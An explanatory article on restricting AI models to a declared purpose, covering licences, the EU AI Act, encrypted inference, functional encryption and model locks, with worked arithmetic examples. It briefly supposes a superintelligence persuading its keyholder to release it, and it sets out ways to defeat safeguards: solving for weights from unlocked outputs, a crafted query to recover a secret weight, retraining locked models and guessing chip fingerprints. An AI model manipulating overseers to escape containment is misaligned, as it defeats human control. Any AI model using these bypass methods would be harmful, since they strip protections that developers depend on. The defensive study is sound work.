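# Encrypted safeguards and mission-defined use restrictions for AI systems

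## What it means to bind an AI program to a declared mission

Binding an AI program to a declared mission means attaching a statement of what people may use it for and a technical barrier that makes it fail when they use it for something else. The statement, which is the mission, names the permitted task, the people who may carry it out and the limits they must keep to. A barrier that relies on a secret key is an encrypted safeguard. Without the key, the program stays unreadable or works too poorly to be useful.

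Most software comes with terms of use that nothing in the software enforces, and most encrypted software runs for anyone who holds the key, whatever they want it for. Some proposals try to combine use restrictions with encryption because large AI models are general tools. The same model can draft a letter to a patient or a letter that defrauds one, much as the same rocket can launch a satellite or carry a warhead. But a rocket has to cross a border, where an official can ask what it is for, while a model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy.

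### The hospital example

Suppose a hospital licenses a language model from the company that developed it, for one task: drafting discharge summaries, the letters in which a hospital tells a patient's family doctor what happened during a stay and what should happen next. The mission reads roughly as follows. Clinical staff of this hospital may use the model to draft discharge summaries for their own patients, and a physician checks every draft before it goes out. Five misuses will serve as the test for each safeguard:

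1. A thief runs a copy of the model elsewhere.
2. The hospital uses the model to rank its patients for an insurer.
3. A buyer retrains the model for another task.
4. A user lies about the purpose of a request.
5. The developer itself changes the mission.

Whether a safeguard works depends on which of these people it has to stop, because they start with different rights and access. The thief has a stolen file and no right to use it. The hospital has a valid licence, working accounts and the patients' records. The buyer obtained the model lawfully and can take time to alter it, while the lying user may have only a text box. The developer holds all the keys.

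### The technical parts

A model consists mostly of its weights, often many billions of numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Whoever has a usable copy of the weights can run the model. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, so they can cut a customer off. Others publish an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and retrain, and they can't cut off people who have downloaded it.

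Fine-tuning is further training that changes what an existing model does. It usually takes a small fraction of the data and computing power of the original training. The developer in the example might fine-tune a general model to write good discharge summaries, and a buyer can just as easily fine-tune that model to do something else.

Encryption scrambles a file so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. It protects weights stored on a disk or sent over a network. But with ordinary encryption, the computer has to unscramble the weights before using them, and whoever controls the computer may then be able to copy them.

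A digital signature uses a pair of keys, one that the signer keeps private and one that the signer publishes. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the text and that nobody has altered it since. If the developer signs the mission, the hospital cannot edit it without detection. The signature proves where the mission came from, but not that anyone follows it.

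A secure enclave is a part of a processor that keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator. The hospital's system administrator could run the model inside one without being able to read the weights. Enclaves come with attestation, in which the chip produces a signed report stating which hardware and software is running.

The developer sends the hospital encrypted weights. The hospital's machine starts an enclave, and the chip signs a report on what is running there. The developer's server compares the report with a list of approved combinations and, if it finds a match, releases the decryption key into the enclave, where the model starts. This gives the developer good evidence that an approved program is running on an approved chip, but no evidence about who will read the summaries or why.

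The enforcement point is where a restriction is checked. In this arrangement it is the developer's server, but it can also be the chip, the model's weights or a court.

### Forms of declaration

The oldest way to bind an AI program to a declared mission is a contract. A hospital, for example, promises to use the model only for discharge summaries, and if it breaks the promise, the developer can end the licence or sue. A contract can be as detailed as the parties like, and a judge can consider motives, which a chip cannot. But a contract binds only those who agreed to it, so it does not bind someone who steals the model. Enforcement also depends on the developer finding out about the breach.

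A responsible-AI licence, or RAIL, puts use restrictions into the terms on which a developer publishes a model. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use Clauses* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, a large website for sharing models. Almost 650,000 had a licence. Of these, 12.1% had a licence with use restrictions and 61.5% had an ordinary open-source licence. An earlier study, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024), covered 77 clauses from seven responsible-AI licences and found that nearly all simply prohibit a particular use.

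A mission allows the hospital to use the AI program only for purposes the text permits. Ranking patients for an insurer is therefore a breach if the text doesn't permit it, even if nobody thought of that use when the mission was signed. A list of prohibitions would allow any use its drafters failed to anticipate. The drawback of a mission is rigidity, because the hospital also needs a new permission for every harmless new use.

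BigScience, the research collaboration behind the open language model BLOOM, wrote a licence that requires users to hold their own users to the same restrictions and reserves the licensor's right to restrict a violator's use of the model "remotely or otherwise". Unlike an encrypted safeguard, this is only a legal right, and the licensor has no channel for exercising it once someone has copied the weights to a computer with no network connection. The same paragraph lets the licensor update the model and obliges users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. In the hospital's case, this would give the developer an opportunity to change what the model does after the deal is done. In their notes on the *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, the drafters say that the restrictions deter misuse because enforcement is always possible, but concede that their "mere presence" might not be enough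 against misuse of openly released models.

The main weakness of use restrictions is that violations are hard to detect. McDuff and colleagues call the tools for tracking adherence "severely lacking". Existing scanners can detect that a company is using licensed code, but they are worse at detecting how. Fingerprinting, which identifies a model by characteristic responses, and watermarks in its output might help a developer trace a model, but tracing it doesn't show what people are doing with it. The same paper raises the possibility that frustrated developers will instead degrade a model's performance in chosen domains, which would build the restriction into the model's weights instead of its licence.

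The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sorts AI systems by risk, attaches legal consequences to a system's declared purpose. *Article 3* defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use its provider means it to have, down to the particular setting and conditions. What counts is how the provider describes that use in its instructions, marketing and technical documentation. In the example, the developer is the provider and the hospital is the "deployer", an organisation that uses the system under its own authority.

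Under *Article 25*, also in the European Commission's text, a deployer who gives a system a new purpose, and so brings it into the Act's high-risk category, legally becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties. The original provider is no longer considered the provider of that system, but it must still give the new one technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. It does not have to give this help if it clearly specified that the system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A declared mission can therefore reduce the developer's duties when a customer departs from it, but it does not prevent a customer such as the hospital from doing so.

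The same patient ranking could be high-risk or not under the law, depending on what an insurer uses it for. *Annex III*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lists risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance as high-risk uses. If the discharge system was not already high-risk, the hospital would become a provider by adapting it to rank patients for decisions on cover or premiums. It probably would not become one if the insurer wanted the ranking only to check claims, because the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) leave claims management out of this category. These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives 2 December 2027 as the start date for the rules on Annex III systems.

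General-purpose models fit the scheme badly because they are sold as having no single purpose. Bertuzzi (2025), in *How AI's 'intended purpose' could define companies' EU regulatory burden*, reported that some providers were already excluding high-risk uses in their acceptable-use policies to limit their regulatory exposure. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make that harder. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or product positioning promote it, and a provider who presents a system as good for nearly everything, without consistent limits, would in effect have declared the high-risk uses too. The guidelines will not be binding even when final. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, adds that the intended purpose can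 be harder to discern for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

According to the law firm Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), the Act itself leaves open who must comply after a downstream company fine-tunes a general-purpose model. In one scenario in the analysis, a modified model counts as "new" once the modification uses a third of the original training computation. A buyer who retrained the hospital's model to filter job applications would normally need far less computation, but Article 25 might still apply to that buyer because this use is on the high-risk list.

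The last form is a record that software can read. The closest existing example comes from a public website run by McDuff and colleagues, where developers could assemble a licence from 10 mandatory and 15 optional clauses. People made 308 licences with it in about 14 months. For each licence, the site stored the full text, the chosen restrictions, a unique identifier and the exact version of the template, and developers could distribute the result as a QR code. A program can look up such a record and find which clauses apply, but it cannot determine from the record whether a request breaks them, because the clauses are still prose about deceiving or harming people. A machine-enforceable record would need entries that a machine can test, such as approved users, approved hardware or an expiry date. Signed missions for AI agents are a step toward this.

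### The gap between purpose and computation

Every form of declaration is hard to automate for the same reason. A purpose depends on what someone wants and what they later do with a result, but an automated mechanism can check only keys, machines, inputs and outputs.

Computer scientists studied the problem in health care well before large language models existed. *On the Semantics of Purpose Requirements in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2011) starts from the American health-privacy rule that staff may use a patient's record only for certain purposes, such as treatment or billing. An auditor enforcing the rule can observe only what a physician does. Since physicians may do the same thing for different purposes, the auditor "can never be sure" which purpose lay behind it. In one of the paper's examples, a physician sends a patient's X-ray for a special test at a private practice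 that he owns, and his purpose may be to get a diagnosis or to earn the fee.

Their solution is to define purpose through planning: an action is for a purpose if the person chose it while planning to achieve that purpose. To compute with this definition they use a Markov decision process, a standard model of choice under uncertainty. It has a set of states (the patient's condition, say, and what is in the record), a set of actions, and the probability P that an action leads from one state to another. A reward r(q, a) measures how well action a serves the purpose in state q. A plan σ picks an action for every state, and its value from state q is

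V(σ, q) = r(q, σ(q)) + γ · Σ P(q′ | q, σ(q)) · V(σ, q′)

The sum runs over the possible next states q′, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The value of a plan is the reward now plus the discounted reward expected later. A physician who cares only about treatment follows a plan with the highest possible value.

The auditor works out all such plans and discards those with redundant steps. For example, if the plain X-ray already shows the problem, sending it to a specialist adds nothing to the diagnosis, so that step was not for diagnosis. The auditor then compares the remaining plans with the log of what happened. If none fits, the physician broke the rule. If one fits, the auditor has learned only that the action could have been for treatment.

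When a rule permits a use "only for" a stated purpose, as a mission does, this kind of audit can prove a violation but not compliance. When a rule prohibits a purpose, the audit can clear a physician whose action could not have served that purpose, but it cannot prove a violation. Both results assume a good model of the hospital and a physician who pursues one purpose at a time. Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that their definition has problems when people pursue several purposes at once, as most people do.

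The problem is more acute for the discharge model. Suppose the hospital asks for ordinary summaries that each end with a line on how much care the patient is likely to need in the coming year, which a family doctor would want to know. An office clerk then copies those lines into a spreadsheet, sorts them and sends the list to an insurer. The misuse happened outside the model, and every request the model received was within the mission.

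Designers therefore substitute something a machine can check for the purpose itself, such as who holds the key, which chip is running the program or what a request looks like. Such a check helps when misuse changes the thing being checked. A thief will usually lack the approved machine and the key. A buyer who retrains the model has to change the weights, which a comparison with the original can reveal. Writing a discharge summary never requires a computer virus, so a filter can block a request for one without information about the user's motives. These checks miss the hospital that sorts its patients in a spreadsheet, because the sorting changes nothing they examine, and a user can get past a check that relies on typed answers by lying.

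It is even harder for these methods to stop the developer from changing the mission, because the developer signs the declaration and issues the keys. A new mission with a valid signature passes the same checks as the old one. The EU definition offers limited help because the provider specifies the intended purpose, although under Article 3 a change to an already assessed purpose counts as a "substantial modification" of the system. Only another key holder, a court, or the developer's own commitments can restrain the developer.

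In the Asilomar approach, experts meet, agree on principles or containment rules for their own field, and voluntarily commit to following them. The approach is named after the Californian conference centre where biologists agreed on rules for recombinant DNA research in 1975. It is the main alternative to built-in barriers, and it depends on restraint by the people who build and run a technology, even where nothing in the technology would stop them.

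## Running a model that stays encrypted

In 2017 Andrew Trask, who founded the privacy software non-profit OpenMined, proposed running an AI model without decrypting its weights. His tutorial *Building Safe A.I* shows how to train a small neural network on unencrypted data while the network stays encrypted. A thief who copies the network gets numbers that are meaningless without the secret key. The operator can run the network but can't read its predictions, which are also encrypted.

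Trask thought encryption could let a company train a valuable model on machines it doesn't trust, and could also let people contain a superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than they are. The system's output would be meaningless until someone with the key decrypted it, and that person could decrypt a single prediction without unlocking the whole network. *Safe crime detection* (Trask, 2017) applied the idea to one declared purpose, using an encrypted network to look for signs of crime without exposing innocent people's data or the network's own workings. Trask's prototype detected spam rather than crime.

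Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, had already described a "cryptographic box" for a dangerous AI system in 2010. One later plan would run the box on a quantum computer, using a quantum form of the one-time pad, a cipher that no amount of computing power can break. That would remove the risk of someone finding a mathematical shortcut to break the encryption. But the system's answers are useless until someone decrypts them, and each decrypted answer gives the system a chance to influence that person. A reader on the forum LessWrong raised this objection to *Building Safe A.I.*, arguing that a superintelligence could probably talk its keeper into releasing it. A discharge model poses no such danger. It matters more to the hospital that whoever holds the key can withhold the answers.

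### Computing on encrypted numbers

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the secret key can read it. Kun (2026) writes in *Updates on HEIR Homomorphic Encryption* that the computer doing the work gets no information about the encrypted inputs, outputs or intermediate values unless someone cracks the cryptography.

Pascal Paillier's 1999 encryption scheme is simple enough to work through by hand. Suppose the developer's model consists of two secret weights, 3 and 2, and outputs a weighted sum of two inputs. The hospital can read its inputs, which are 2 and 3. The output should be 3 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 12.

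1. The developer picks two secret primes, 5 and 7, and publishes their product, n = 35. From the primes it computes the secret key λ = 12, the least common multiple of 5 − 1 and 7 − 1.
2. To encrypt a number m, the developer picks a random number r that shares no factor with 35 and computes (1 + 35m) · r³⁵ mod 1225. Here 1225 is 35², and "mod" means keeping only the remainder after division. With r = 2, the weight 3 becomes 683. With r = 3, the weight 2 becomes 222.
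3. The hospital raises each encrypted weight to the power of the matching input and multiplies the results: 683² · 222³ mod 1225 = 747.
4. The developer computes 747¹² mod 1225 = 141, then (141 − 1) / 35 = 4. It multiplies this by 3, the number that undoes λ (12 × 3 = 36, which leaves 1 on division by 35), and gets 12.

Multiplying two encrypted numbers adds the numbers hidden inside them. The product (1 + 35a) · (1 + 35b) equals 1 + 35(a + b) + 1225ab, and the last term drops out because only the remainder after division by 1225 is kept. Raising an encrypted number to a power therefore multiplies the hidden number by that power. The random factors make encryptions of equal weights look different, and they cancel out when the key holder raises the result to the power λ. The hospital has computed an encryption of 12 without learning the weights or the answer. Because 35 is easy to factor,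 a real n has hundreds of digits.

Paillier's scheme can't multiply two encrypted numbers, which a neural network with encrypted weights must do from its second layer on, because the first layer's results are already encrypted. Fully homomorphic encryption supports any number of additions and multiplications. According to IBM Research's *Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, Craig Gentry introduced the first plausible scheme in 2009. The obstacle had been the small random error, or noise, in each encrypted number, which grows with every operation until decryption fails. Gentry's solution, bootstrapping, runs the decryption procedure under encryption, which produces a new encryption of the same number with less noise.

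Most encrypted language models now use a scheme called CKKS, which packs thousands of numbers into one encrypted object and computes on all of them at once. CKKS can add, multiply and shift numbers, but it can't directly compute the exponentials and division that language models use, so programmers approximate these with polynomials. The resulting calculation is very long and has to stop regularly for bootstrapping. Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues (2025) needed 5,890 bootstraps in *Cerium* to process a prompt of 128 tokens (words or parts of words) with Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights.

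### A key for one approved function

In the Paillier example, the key that decrypts the answer also decrypts 683 and 222. If the developer gave the hospital that key so that doctors could read their summaries, the hospital could also decrypt the weights.

Functional encryption would solve this. The owner of a master key issues restricted keys, each of which reveals only the value of one function of the encrypted data. The developer could give the hospital a key that lets it generate a discharge summary from a patient's record without decrypting the weights. This would be the closest cryptographic equivalent to a mission-defined restriction, since the key would specify the permitted task.

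Even a perfect restricted key reveals information about the model through the outputs it unlocks. Suppose the hospital gets one key that reveals the toy model's output for the inputs 2 and 3, and another for the inputs 1 and 1. It learns 12 and 5, which give it two equations with two unknowns, so it can solve for the weights, 3 and 2. Nobody can solve for billions of weights so easily, but a customer can collect a model's answers and train a copy on them. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) likewise acknowledges that keeping a model's weights on the server may deter casual copying but "does not prevent extraction by a determined client".

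Efficient functional encryption exists for weighted sums and for formulas that multiply pairs of encrypted numbers. Schemes for arbitrary functions exist in theory, but they require too much computation to run a language model.

Program obfuscation, a more ambitious approach, rewrites a program so that anyone can run it but nobody can understand how it works. The developer could hide the decryption key inside the program, along with a check for a signed mission, and the hospital would no longer need to ask anyone to decrypt its drafts. Boaz Barak and colleagues proved in 2001 that perfect obfuscation is impossible for some programs. Cryptographers turned to a weaker goal, indistinguishability obfuscation, which ensures that if two programs of equal size compute the same thing, nobody can tell which one an obfuscated version came from. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed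 how to build this from assumptions that most cryptographers find credible. Their construction is far too slow for large models, and indistinguishability obfuscation doesn't ensure that a particular secret stays hidden. A thief could also copy the obfuscated program and run it for its approved task without paying.

### The cost of encrypted inference

Recent research mostly encrypts the prompt and leaves the weights readable, the reverse of Trask's design, usually so that a customer can use a cloud model without showing its owner any private data. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation*, say they do not protect the weights. *FHEON* (2025), a framework for building encrypted neural networks, also leaves them unencrypted, though it mentions encrypting them as a possible extension. *Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025)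 treats encrypting the weights and encrypting the prompt as both standard, and says the choice affects only speed.

Encrypting the weights as well as the prompt could slow the model considerably. When only the prompt is encrypted, the server multiplies encrypted numbers by readable weights. If the weights were encrypted too, nearly all of these multiplications would involve two encrypted numbers, which takes longer. The model would also need more memory. Jayashankar and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B's weights, about 16 gigabytes in ordinary use, grow to 112 terabytes in the form that CKKS needs. They compressed them to 982 gigabytes by using repetition in that form, but encryption would hide the repetition. The timings below are all for systems where only the prompts are encrypted, so they probably understate how long Trask's design would take.

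A language model first reads the whole prompt and then generates its answer one token at a time. With encryption, the model run by Jayashankar and colleagues took 241 seconds on a single Nvidia B200 chip to read a 128-token prompt and produce the first token. Without encryption, the same step took 0.02 seconds, so encryption made it roughly 12,000 times slower. The encrypted step took 43 seconds on eight chips.

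Better software is closing part of the speed gap. On one H100, an older Nvidia chip, Fan and colleagues cut the time for a 128-token prompt from 1,652 seconds with an earlier method to 366 by rearranging how the numbers are packed. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) then reached 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 on eight, using a compiler that automatically divides the work. The single-chip time is still about 3,000 times the 0.03 seconds that Jayashankar and colleagues measured on an H100 without encryption.

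Generating the rest of the answer is the bigger problem for the hospital. In *ROSETTA*, Yu, Ding and colleagues (2026) measured the time per generated token on one A100, also an older chip, with 512 tokens of context. GPT-2, a small model from 2019, took 1.31 minutes, the 1.1-billion-weight TinyLlama took 2.71 and Llama-3-8B took 5.18. At Llama-3-8B's rate, a 400-token discharge summary would take about 35 hours. The quality of the text would hardly suffer, since the approximations worsened the predictions of four models of similar size by only 1.4% on average, by the usual measure.

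Speed figures from different papers may not be directly comparable. *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.61 minutes per token for Llama-3-8B on an A100, but the ROSETTA team rebuilt that system for comparison and measured 8.16 minutes.

Many systems also need the key holder to take part at every token, because the server can't read the token it has just produced and feed it back into the model. Kanpak and Unat (2026) avoid this in *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* by choosing each token under encryption, so the key holder can stay offline until the whole answer is ready. On an H100, their version of GPT-2 took 4,630 seconds to process the prompt and then 544 seconds per token.

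One alternative to pure homomorphic encryption is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties compute on shares of the data that are meaningless on their own. The survey *From Models to Services* (2026) cites a three-party system that needed about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. It rates cryptographic methods as offering the strongest guarantees of those it covers, but notes that most researchers test them only on models the size of BERT, a 2018 language model with about 110 million weights. *SLIP-SEC* (2025) protects the model instead of the prompt, as Trask wanted. It divides the weights between a trusted party and an untrusted one and masks the intermediate results with random numbers, so the untrusted party can do its share of the work but can't reconstruct the model.

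Chips designed for encrypted computation may shorten these times. Intel demonstrated one in 2026 that performs the basic operations 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*. The gain over the timings above would be much smaller, because those were measured on graphics chips, which are already far faster than ordinary processors at this work (158 times faster in the Cachemir tests).

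Jayashankar and colleagues argue that encrypted inference already suits work that can wait, such as a hospital running a genetic-risk model on data too sensitive to show the model's owner. This is plausible for a model that returns a single score, but not for one that writes letters. Secure enclaves are a much faster substitute, but they require trust in the chip.

### The key holder as gatekeeper

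Under Trask's design, the hospital has to send each encrypted draft to the developer for decryption. The developer can refuse, which gives it control over the model's use. But decryption also lets the developer read every discharge summary, and privacy law may forbid the hospital from sharing them.

The developer also cannot tell from an encrypted number how the hospital produced it. Paillier's scheme lets anyone encrypt, so the hospital can encrypt the number 20, multiply the result by the encrypted weight, 683, and ask the developer to decrypt the product. The developer sees 23, which looks like any other answer. The hospital then subtracts 20 to get the secret weight, 3. To prevent this, the developer would have to demand proof that each result came from the approved program. Homomorphic encryption doesn't provide that proof, and adding it would take more computing time in a process that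 is already slow.

Even if the hospital runs the approved program, the developer still has to judge the purpose from the decrypted text, and a summary that mentions the patient's future care is equally useful to the family doctor and for the insurer's ranking.

If the customer holds the key, as in most of the research, the provider can't even see the text. Min, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HE-Guardrail*, point out that the secrecy that protects honest customers also hides malicious prompts from the server. Their solution is to run a safety filter under encryption as well. The server computes

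Z = g · Y + (1 − g) · R + ε

where Y is the model's answer, R is a standard refusal, and g is close to 1 if the filter accepts the request and close to 0 if it doesn't. The server never learns g. Because g might come out as 0.01 instead of exactly 0, a trace of the forbidden answer could remain in Z, and the random noise ε hides it. Min and colleagues tried three existing filters with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the encrypted versions made nearly the same decisions as the ordinary ones. So a provider can enforce a rule on requests that nobody at the company can read. The rule still has to be one that a filter can apply to the prompt or to the model's internal signals, and the hospital's request for a summary would pass.

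Human approval can take far longer than the computation it controls. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a trial in which OpenMined tested a model with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, without either side revealing confidential material to the other. The trial used an enclave instead of homomorphic encryption, with GPT-2 and five rows of data standing in for the real assets. Preparing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Data transfer and computation took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. A hospital could not repeat this process for every letter, so in practice the developer would approve a type of request once and then decrypt automatically.

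Of the five misuses, this design is best at stopping the thief, who gets unreadable weights and answers unless they also steal the key. It also hinders the buyer who wants to retrain the model. Trask's network can learn while encrypted, so the buyer could fine-tune it without reading the weights, but would still need the developer to decrypt the new model's answers. A developer that required proof of which weights produced the answers would refuse. Encryption doesn't stop a user who lies, since the user can tell the gatekeeper the same lie. Nor does it stop the hospital's patient ranking, for the reason already given.

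The developer can change the mission because it holds both the key and the original weights. It could split the key with the hospital and a regulator so that decryption required all three. Either of them could then block a new use of the hospital's copy, but the developer could still encrypt the original weights under a new key and sell them to someone else.

### Whether the encryption will hold

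These schemes are only as secure as the mathematical problems behind them are hard. CKKS relies on a version of a problem called learning with errors. An attacker sees many linear equations about a set of secret numbers, each equation with a small random error, and has to find the secret. School algebra would be enough if there were no errors, but with them the best known methods take far too long if the numbers are large enough. The problem belongs to the mathematics of lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

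In 2026 an AI system found a serious weakness in HAWK, another scheme based on lattices. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers can't forge, and it had survived two years of expert review. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

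The attack doesn't carry over directly to encrypted models. HAWK depends on the difficulty of recognising a simple lattice after someone has rotated it, which is a different problem from learning with errors. But the attack shows how quickly a safety margin can shrink. Cerium, Cachemir and ROSETTA all aimed for 128-bit security, meaning that the best known attack should take about 2¹²⁸ steps. An attack that halved the exponent would need 2⁶⁴, which a well-funded attacker could manage. Developers could choose larger numbers and accept slower models, but this wouldn't protect copies already stolen, because a thief can keep an encrypted file for years and wait for a better attack.

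*Google DeepMind announces AI-assisted research into two weaknesses in legacy 1024-bit RSA* (Digg, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's AI agents, guided by human experts, found two weaknesses in RSA, an older system, when used with 1024-bit keys. One gets around older protections for digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. Neither affects learning with errors, but factoring would break Paillier's scheme because its public number n, like an RSA key, is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who factors n, as in splitting 35 into 5 and 7, can work out λ and decrypt everything. A 1024-bit Paillier key is therefore no longer a safe choice, though the published methods still cannot break longer keys.

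The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (December 2026) says the companies restricted access to weaknesses found in their research and reported them to the US government. It says the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. Outsiders can't yet tell whether they affect learning with errors.

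## Locking a model to a secret key or a particular chip

A developer can lock a model by altering it so that it works badly unless the user has a secret or the right chip. A thief who copies the file then gets a model that does little better than random guessing. Locking adds almost no computation, whereas running a language model under encryption makes it thousands of times slower. However, locking lacks most of encryption's mathematical guarantee.

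Some locked models work properly only when the user alters the input in a secret way. In *ModelLock*, Gao, Sun and colleagues (2024) used an AI image editor to redraw 95% of a set of training pictures in a chosen style, such as oil pastel, and kept the correct labels. They left the other 5% unedited and gave them wrong labels. A model trained on this mixture recognises pictures in the chosen style but misjudges ordinary ones. The key is the text instruction for the editor, which an authorised user needs to redraw each picture before giving it to the model. Average accuracy was 93.94% for an unlocked model, 5.72% for the locked model on ordinary pictures and 92.28% for the locked model on pictures redrawn with the key.

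The lock was weaker on chest X-rays, the test closest to hospital work. The score, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect, fell from about 84% to 70% for one model and 62% for another, so a thief would still have a model that diagnoses better than chance.

FMLock, a similar design from 2023, adds one secret pattern of random noise, rather than a style, to the training images. *Identity Lock* (2025) fine-tunes a language model to answer properly only if the prompt contains a secret wake word, and its tests covered six open models and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The developer could build the wake word into the hospital's software, which would add it to every request.

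### Three neurons and a three-bit key

Other locks make the network's computation depend on a key. *LLA* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes an older lock called HPNN, which uses a key stored in the chip. Each bit of the key determines whether the chip flips the sign of the value of one neuron, a small computing unit in the network.

Suppose a model ends in three neurons, which output 2, 3 and 1 for a certain patient. The last step multiplies these by the weights 3, −1 and 2 and adds the results to get a score of 6 − 3 + 2 = 5. A positive score means the letter should recommend a follow-up appointment.

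The developer picks the key 101, where 1 means "flip". In the file it ships, it reverses the signs of the first and third weights, so they read −3, −1 and −2. A chip with the right key flips the first and third outputs, which become −2, 3 and −1. The two reversals cancel out, and the score is 5 again. Other keys give other scores:

| Key in the chip | Calculation | Score | Follow-up? |
|---|---|---|---|
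| 101 (right) | 6 − 3 + 2 | 5 | Yes |
| 000 | −6 − 3 − 2 | −11 | No |
| 001 | −6 − 3 + 2 | −7 | No |
| 100 | 6 − 3 − 2 | 1 | Yes |

With the key 000, which is the same as having no key, the model gives the opposite advice. But it still gives the right advice with the key 100, which is also wrong. All four keys that begin with 1 lead to a follow-up, because the first neuron contributes more than the other two together.

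Large networks have the same weakness because only a few of their neurons matter much. HPNN flips the value one step earlier than in this example, and the developer trains the network with the flips in place. When Li and colleagues applied HPNN to language models, wrong keys did only slight damage in most configurations.

### Locks that depend on compression or on the chip

In *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware*, Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration of locks that need no password. They assume an attacker who has the model's weights and knows its architecture but lacks the authorised hardware. They do not try to stop anyone with physical access to an authorised machine.

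Their "soft" locks make a model hard to compress. People often shrink a model to run it on cheaper hardware, either by deleting some of its weights (pruning) or by storing each weight with fewer digits (quantisation), and chips differ in which compressed formats they handle well. To lock a model against pruning, the developer fine-tunes it to minimise

L = ℓ(p₁) + λ · (ε − ℓ(p₂))²

Here ℓ(p) is the model's error after someone has pruned a share p of its weights. The first term keeps the error low at the permitted pruning level, p₁. The second term is smallest when the error at the forbidden level, p₂, equals a chosen high value, ε, and λ sets how much this term counts. The experiments used ε = 5 and λ = 1.

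ResNet18, a small image-recognition network, sorted CIFAR-10 images into ten classes with 93% accuracy at the permitted level of pruning. At the forbidden level, with 25% of its weights pruned, it scored 10%, the same as guessing. The language model BERT's accuracy at telling positive film reviews from negative ones fell from 93% to 50%. Authorised users usually lost no accuracy, although in one setting a larger network, ResNet50, lost 10 percentage points at recognising flowers. The quantisation locks were less reliable. One meant to separate two 8-bit formats reduced ResNet18's accuracy to 47% for authorised users, and accuracy was only 6 points lower for everyone else.

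Clifford and colleagues also tested how well the soft locks resist attack. After about five passes through the data, retraining restored most of the accuracy of image models locked against 50% pruning, but it did not bring models locked at 5% or 25% back to the level of an unlocked model. BERT recovered about as fast as an ordinary pruned BERT learns the same tasks. Another way of altering the weights, which takes much less computation, restored a lot of accuracy in some setups and hardly any in others. A thief can also imitate the permitted format in software, which keeps the accuracy but made OPT-2.7B, a language model with 2.7 billion weights, take about twice as long to read a prompt. The slowdown might deter a company that wants to sell a stolen model cheaply at scale, but it probably wouldn't deter someone who only wants to use it.

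The "hard" locks scramble the weights with a fingerprint of the chip. One fingerprint is the number of clock cycles that an Nvidia chip takes to add numbers repeatedly. Another comes from tiny rounding errors that differ between chip models. A third is the pattern that appears in a chip's memory when the chip powers up, which varies even between chips of the same model. The authorised machine measures its own fingerprint and uses it to unscramble the weights as it loads them.

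ResNet18 kept its full 95.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the right fingerprint and scored 10% with a wrong one. Unscrambling took 0.3 to 2.7 seconds of processor time when the model loaded and added no processor time after that.

The clock fingerprint is easy to guess because it has at most 20 bits, or about a million possible values. At the speeds in the paper, trying them all on the small test model would take one processor 4 to 33 days, and less time if many processors shared the work. Many thieves wouldn't need to guess, because two Nvidia cards, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, have the same clock fingerprint, so a model locked to one also runs on the other. The memory fingerprint has more than 256 bits, which is too many to guess.

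A routine update to the machine-learning software could lock a hospital out of its model, because the rounding-error fingerprint changes with the software version. Clifford and colleagues suggest allowing for small hardware differences, and acknowledge that none of their locks provides security on its own.

### A key that survives updates

Developers update their models often, and an update can undo a lock. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free*, applied three earlier locks to ResNet-152, an image network trained on handwritten digits, and then fine-tuned it on CIFAR-100, a hundred-class image dataset. The updated model still reached 76% to 87% accuracy without the key.

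Their own lock, AdaLoc, relies on a small share of a network's weights that accounts for most of its performance. The developer ranks the neurons in each layer by the total size of their weights and uses the weights of the top 5% as the key. The locked copy has zeros in their place, and an authorised machine restores the missing values, ideally inside a secure enclave. Later fine-tuning changes only the weights in the key, so the developer can send customers a new key instead of a whole new model.

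The assumed attacker has the complete locked model, knows its architecture and can alter it freely with a limited amount of suitable training data, but can't break into the enclave that holds the key.

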